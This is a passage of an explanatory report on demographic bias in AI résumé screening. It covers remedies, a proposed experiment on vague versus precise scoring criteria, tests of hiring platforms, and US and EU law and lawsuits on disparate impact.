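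Requiring the model to quote the résumé for each score should prevent some plain mistakes. Vaishampayan and colleagues found 31 large disagreements in which GPT-4 had credited or penalised something that the résumé didn't state. In one case, it assumed that an applicant knew Word and Excel because they had been a project manager for five years. Nobody seems to have tested whether requiring quotations reduces demographic gaps. A model can quote accurately and still read the same line generously for one applicant and strictly for another, as Claude apparently did with "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". Asking for a rationale hasn't reliably helped. Requiring quotations also favours applicants who know to state everything explicitly. The rubric needs a separate answer for "no evidence", or applicants may get low scores for things their résumés don't mention, as happened with certificates.

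Hiding personal details works when they are the only cue. In one experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had models play job seekers and rate their interest in job adverts. Switching from inclusive to cultural-fit wording lowered interest by 1.60 points for a Black persona, 0.68 for a White persona, and 0.73 for a persona with no stated race. Real documents are harder to anonymize because the writing itself is a cue to who the writer is. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) used a collection of over 25,000 student essays. When GPT-4o made a guess, it correctly identified the writer's gender 86–96% of the time and their first-language background 75–87% of the time.

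The model's scoring biases persisted whether or not it had identified the writer's language background correctly. It may therefore respond to features of the writing without drawing any conclusion about the writer, and hiding the writer's identity wouldn't prevent this. For the same reason, *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces demographic labels with differences in writing style. An employer could have software rewrite every application in one style, but this would destroy evidence of how well people write. Deleting languages and volunteering from applications would also discard experience that some jobs need.

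Scoring each criterion in its own request has the clearest technical benefit and perhaps the least effect on fairness. It shows the employer more clearly which criterion has a gap, but a seven-criterion rubric then needs seven requests per applicant instead of one. A biased score for fit is still biased when the model gives it alone, and it still counts toward the total. Separate scoring is most useful for deciding whether one of the other remedies is worth adopting.

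### An experiment on one trait

No published experiment has changed only the vagueness of a criterion and measured the effect on the bias gap. FAIRE compares fit with skills, but these criteria differ in subject as well as vagueness, and most studies of rubric format include no demographic cues. Isolating the effect of vagueness would require scoring the same paired résumés on one trait, using both a vague and a precise wording.

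Take the ability to explain technical work to people outside the field. The vague version could be "Communication: how well would this person get on with our clients? 1 = poorly, 5 = extremely well." The precise version would also run from 1 to 5:

- 1: the résumé mentions no occasion on which the applicant explained technical work to non-specialists
- 3: it describes one such occasion and names the audience
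- 5: it describes at least two, with a result from at least one of them

Scores of 2 and 4 would need anchors too, and unpaid work should count. Suppose an applicant's résumé includes the line "Briefed hospital managers every month on the new booking system". This earns a 3 under the precise wording, whatever the applicant's name. With the vague wording, the model has to decide whether monthly briefings suggest someone clients would like, and the name could affect that decision.

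The model would score each wording in a separate request, several times, so that neither score could influence the other and the researchers could measure ordinary instability. For résumé $i$, with cues for groups $g$ and $h$, the quantity of interest is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{s_v(x_i^g)-s_v(x_i^h)}{\sigma_v}-\frac{s_p(x_i^g)-s_p(x_i^h)}{\sigma_p}\right]$$

where $v$ is the vague wording, $p$ is the precise one and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across applicants. Since models differ in which group they favour, the researchers could use a first batch of résumés to find the direction and a second batch to test for amplification. They would also need to report the two gaps separately, because $A$ can be large when the wordings favour opposite groups.

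The size of a bias expressed in standard deviations depends on which standard deviation is used. Webster reports that the fast version of Mistral's Le Chat penalised White men applying for a human resources job by 6.9 standard deviations, though the actual difference was 6.3 points out of 100. The first figure is so large because the difference was divided by the variation in scores when the model graded the same résumé repeatedly, which was tiny, instead of by the spread among different applicants.

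A further set of résumés would check whether the model can detect the trait at all, by leaving out the line about the briefings. Webster shows why this is necessary. The fast version of Grok had almost no demographic gaps for two of the three jobs, but it gave 92 out of 100 both to a suitable résumé for the human resources job and to one written for a fraud-prevention job. These invented results show how the check would affect the conclusion:

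| | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the first name | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Average score with the second name | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation across applicants | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Standardized gap | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Points gained from the line about briefings | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Name gap as a share of that gain | 50% | 6% |

With the vague wording, the raw gap is only twice as large as with the precise wording, but the standardized gap is four times as large, and the name matters half as much as real evidence of the skill. The smaller gap would not be a reason to prefer the precise wording if the line about briefings had added nothing under that wording.

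The study would need more résumés than FAIRE had. If the bracketed difference in the formula has a standard deviation of 0.5 across résumés, 97 résumés would give an 80% chance of detecting an $A$ of about 0.14. Detecting an $A$ of 0.05 with the same probability would take nearly 800 résumés. Testing each résumé with two names and two wordings, with and without the line, and repeating each test five times would take about 32,000 requests per model. Adding a neutral insertion, and versions with clubs and languages as well as names, would take more requests. The essay study in *LLM Judges as Raters* used more than 110,000, so the size of the experiment isn't a serious obstacle.

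## Deployed hiring systems and the law on subjective criteria

Employers seldom publish the rubrics they give to language models, so it is hard to tell how many real applicants get a score for cultural fit. The public evidence comes from vendors' descriptions of their products, a few outside tests, one very large set of hiring records and some lawsuits. American courts have dealt with vague promotion criteria since the 1980s, but the newer laws and lawsuits about AI screening mostly concern which applicants pass.

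### What employers ask the systems to score

No published survey seems to measure how often employers' rubrics include cultural fit. Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* (2026) lists the most common uses of AI among hiring managers, including screening applications (58%), matching candidates to jobs by skills (44%) and AI-assisted video interviews (18%). Scoring cultural fit isn't on the list, but a manager whose screening tool scores it would probably report using AI for screening.

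MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans involved in hiring, and 51% said they use AI to flag "risky" candidates, such as those who change jobs often or have gaps in employment. Employers can easily check whether a candidate has a gap, but treating it as a sign of unreliability is a guess about character. Gaps probably count more often against people who have been ill or raised children. MyPerfectResume sells résumé-writing tools, and its survey was not limited to language models.

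The recruitment company Talenteria explains in *Annex A* (2026) that its screening tool used to apply broad default criteria, such as work experience, skills and education, which employers could change. The current version, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, extracts narrower criteria from the job description, such as particular technologies or certificates. This resembles the move from vague to precise criteria that might reduce bias, but Talenteria gives no demographic results from before or after the change. A job description that asks for a "team player" could also still add a personality trait to the rubric.

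A lawsuit against Eightfold, whose hiring platform many large companies use, alleges that the platform labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before a person reads their applications (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs' allegations don't establish how much the labels affect the score.

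Applicants usually learn even less about these tools. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reviewed employers' privacy notices for *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* and found that most weren't specific enough, with many giving only general information about the tools. Researchers face the same problem. Recruiters in Japan commonly assess organisational fit, but companies often keep their standards private, so the rubric in *AutoScreen-FW* relies on published career advice. Filatova and colleagues note that practitioners are drawn to automated culture-fit evaluation, although its validity is often unclear.

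### Identical CVs on two recruitment platforms

For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the British campaign group Privacy International tested Talenteria and another platform, Manatal, in January and February of that year. Using free trials, it posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. It sent the same CV to all ten adverts for each job, and later repeated this with CVs written by ChatGPT. It also gave the same scripted answers in several AI video interviews on Talenteria.

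| Identical submission | Platform | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal officer CV | Talenteria | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist CV | Talenteria | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Technologist CV by ChatGPT | Manatal | 55% | 78% |
| Legal officer interview | Talenteria | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |

Some scores were steadier. Manatal gave the original technologist CV 28% in eight of ten attempts. But on Talenteria, the same legal officer CV would have passed eight times and failed twice with a rejection threshold of 6.

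The explanations that came with the scores partly reveal the hidden rubrics. Talenteria explained one legal officer score by saying that the applicant had under three years of relevant experience, "below the 7-year threshold for a higher score". That seems to be an anchor anyone could check. It also cited a lack of "depth in human rights and legal advocacy", which takes more judgement to assess. Neither platform explained how it turned such remarks into a number.

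Precise criteria caused problems too. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) lists the screening questions that staff set on Talenteria. One was about programming languages and had the expected answer "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript". The test applicant, who knew three of the five as well as Rust and SQL, got one star out of four and the verdict "No match". The question did not specify how many of the languages an applicant needed to know. Talenteria replied that employers should use these questions for strict requirements such as a licence or a work permit.

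Privacy International didn't compare demographic groups, so its results concern noise and not bias. They do suggest that an outside test for bias would be hard. Ten scores from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the legal officer scores would be roughly 0.56 points. With that much noise, a researcher would need nearly 500 pairs of CVs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point gap between two names.

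The platform might also change before the researcher finished, since Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. The tested version used older OpenAI models, and the company has since started letting recruiters override the scores.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

American law assesses bias mainly through outcomes for real applicants, not paired CVs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant can claim disparate treatment, meaning that the employer discriminated on purpose, or disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice excludes one group far more than another without a good enough reason.

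Federal guidelines offer a rough test for the second kind of claim. If an employer selects a share $s_g$ of applicants from group $g$ and a share $s_h$ from the group it selects most often, the impact ratio is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_h}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. The ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance when groups are small, so analysts usually also require the difference to be statistically significant.

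Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

The finance job shows adverse impact against Black applicants and the warehouse job shows it against White applicants, but the combined figures show neither.

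The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria whose scores are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation. One group scores half a standard deviation lower on cultural fit and the same on everything else, so its total is about 0.22 standard deviations lower. An employer that interviews 60% of the other group will interview about 51% of this one, a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviews only 10% of the other group will interview 6.6% of this one, a ratio of 0.66. The bias in the fit score is the same in both cases, but only the stricter employer would fail the test. Nor could anyone tell from the ratio that cultural fit caused the difference.

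### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the four-fifths rule to an unusually large set of real decisions. The vendor pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust, altruism and planning ability, and a statistical model, rather than a language model reading résumés, scored their play.

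Pymetrics built each model using game data from at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success and random profiles from its database as the contrast. In effect, the score measured how closely an applicant resembled the employer's current employees. Many of Rivera's interviewers meant something similar by "fit", although pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from each model.

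Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratios were 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, both above the four-fifths threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

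Chance is unlikely to explain this. The researchers corrected for having tested hundreds of positions, and the same procedure found adverse impact against White applicants in only 0.5% of positions. In the affected positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed if the models had recommended each group at the same rate as the most favoured one.

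The paper reports that 26% of Black applicants' applications were to affected positions and that 30.7% of Black applicants applied to such positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, instead gives 26% as the share of applicants. Neither figure measures how many Black applicants lost a job because of their race, since many who applied to affected positions were recommended anyway.

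The summary also describes the tools as increasing racial bias, but the study does not compare them with how the same employers hired without them. It has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and it relies on the 40% of applicants who stated their race.

On the claim about subjective criteria, the study provides evidence about trait scoring, not vague wording. The games left a grader nothing to interpret, and a given model always gave the same play the same score. Evidently, measuring a trait precisely doesn't guarantee similar outcomes for different groups. The records can't show whether undefined traits would produce larger differences.

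### Subjective criteria in the Supreme Court

The law on vague criteria goes back to the case of Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank with about 80 staff. In 1980 and 1981 she applied for promotion to four supervisory jobs, and each went to a white colleague. The bank had no precise criteria for these jobs and relied on the judgement of white supervisors who knew the candidates. Someone apparently told Watson that the teller's job involved "a lot of money ... for blacks to have to count".

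In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that employees can challenge discretionary promotion systems under disparate-impact law, which does not require proof of intent. Its earlier disparate-impact decisions had all concerned standardised requirements, such as written tests and diplomas. A federal appeals court, following its own precedent, had therefore required Watson to prove intentional discrimination because she was challenging a discretionary system. The Supreme Court reasoned that under this rule, an employer with a discriminatory test could escape a disparate-impact challenge just by adding a short interview. It also reasoned that supervisors with no conscious wish to discriminate might still act on "subconscious stereotypes and prejudices". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the bank had discriminated.

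All eight justices who took part agreed that disparate-impact claims could cover subjective criteria, but they disagreed about proof. Justice O'Connor and three others wanted plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, even when an employer mixed subjective judgements with fixed rules. They also thought employers might find subjective criteria easier to defend than tests, since managers need qualities that no test measures well. Justice Blackmun, joined by two others, warned that this approach could reward employers for adopting "vague, inoffensive-sounding subjective criteria". He wanted employers to prove that their criteria related to the job, through studies, expert testimony or past experience.

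Congress largely adopted Blackmun's view of the burden of proof in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Once plaintiffs show that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Plaintiffs must still identify the particular practice, unless they show that the parts of the decision process can't be separated for analysis.

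That exception could matter for language models. If a system stores a separate score for cultural fit, the criterion is easy to analyse, and a court might expect plaintiffs to analyse it separately. If the model gives only one overall verdict, plaintiffs have a better argument for challenging the whole system. The employer's defence may also be harder than the bank's would have been, because Watson's supervisors knew the candidates, whereas a model has to infer fit from a CV. The employer would need to show both that fit matters in the job and that the model can detect it.

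In 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability. Bommasani and colleagues consider its effect on employment law unclear. The order didn't repeal Title VII, and private applicants are still suing.

### Lawsuits against the vendors

The most important of these suits is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that screening tools sold by Workday, a maker of personnel software, disadvantage applicants who are Black, over forty or disabled, among others. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares applicants' skills with the job's requirements, which is among the most objective screening criteria.

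In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group. It called Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy" and said the central issue was whether the system has a disparate impact on people over forty. Workday argued against a group claim because the effect could vary between employers, but the court rejected that argument, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports. The age claim therefore concerns the whole system's effect on applicants, not how it scores any one criterion. If the plaintiffs rely on figures pooled across employers, they risk missing the kind of discrimination that was visible in the pymetrics records only when each position was examined separately.

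Plaintiffs may struggle to get the figures at all. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Workday also doesn't have to hand over its customers' applicant records. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday's contracts make the customers the owners of those records, so the plaintiffs have to pursue the employers for them instead. Workday does have to produce federal workforce reports about its own staff, whose applications it processes with the same tools.

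A later ruling comes closer to examining what a system uses as evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June the judge allowed one plaintiff to argue that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or a pattern of treatment and recovery, as a proxy for disability. The judge also let claims under California law proceed, but dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

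*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* involves scores that look much more like trait judgements, but it isn't a discrimination case. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold compiled reports on them without the disclosures and the chance to dispute errors that credit-reporting law requires. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only supplies software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, applicants might be able to see and challenge a label such as "introvert", but the court would not have considered whether such labels favour one group.

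### Audits and documentation

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex and race from the tool's output. If the output is a score, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require separate figures for criteria such as skills and fit.

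An audit at the median can miss a larger gap among the top scorers. In the five-criterion example, with two groups of equal size, it would give a ratio of about 0.84, but an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would have a ratio near 0.66. Another weakness, still present when Bommasani and colleagues described it in 2026, is that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply records from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them all. They also cite research showing that employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect.

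Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI systems, but a federal judge paused its enforcement in April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the AI company xAI had challenged the law as unconstitutional, and Colorado's attorney general joined the request to pause the case because the legislature might replace the law.

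The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. IAPP's *Algorithmic Bosses* (2026), a presentation for privacy professionals, lists the resulting duties. Vendors must document their systems, have them assessed before sale and design them for human oversight. Employers must monitor the risks, keep logs for at least six months and tell their workers about the system.

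These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers may not have to comply yet. The Act doesn't prescribe a test like the four-fifths rule, either for single criteria or for final decisions. But a regulator with access to the documentation and logs could ask how a vendor defines cultural fit and compare the scores its system produces. Applicants and outside researchers currently can't do this.
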